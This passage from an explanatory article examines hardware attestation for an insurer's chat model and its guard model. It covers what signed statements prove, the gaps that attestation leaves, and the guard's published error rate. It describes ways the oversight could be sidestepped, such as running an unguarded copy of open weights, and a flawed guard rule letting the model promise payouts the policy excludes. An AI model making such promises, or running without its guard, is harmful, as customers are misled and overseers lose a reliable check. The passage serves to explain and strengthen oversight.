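> Every reply in our chat window comes with a signed hardware statement that version 3 of G approved it. Customers can check this statement. Our provider states that M wrote the reply.

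#### Both attested

All three parties can now compare the hash of M's weights and settings with the one in an external evaluator's report. They can also check whether the measured code of M and G limits where it sends or stores text. This only partly supports the data claim, because the insurer's chat software, which runs outside the TEEs, also handles the text.

Evidence for coverage may get weaker, because no provider counts M's replies if the insurer runs M itself. If M's weights are open, the insurer could also run a second copy without G, and a regulator would need another company's delivery records to notice that copy.

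Attestation also can't correct a badly chosen rule. Bicakci notes that if a scoring rubric is flawed, attestation proves only that the system applied the flawed rubric consistently. If G's rules let M promise payouts that the policy excludes, every such promise will come with a valid statement. The published sentence should therefore include G's error rate. If G missed 46% of unsafe examples in a test, as Llama Guard 3 did on ToxicChat, the insurer could write:

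> Every reply in our chat window comes with signed hardware statements that customers can check. These attest that the version of M tested in August 2026 wrote the reply and that version 3 of G approved it. In its own test, version 3 of G missed 46% of unsafe examples.

This sentence stops being true when the insurer changes M's weights or system prompt. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* treats outdated assurance as a source of uncertainty, not as a pass, so the insurer would have to withdraw the sentence until someone tested the new version.
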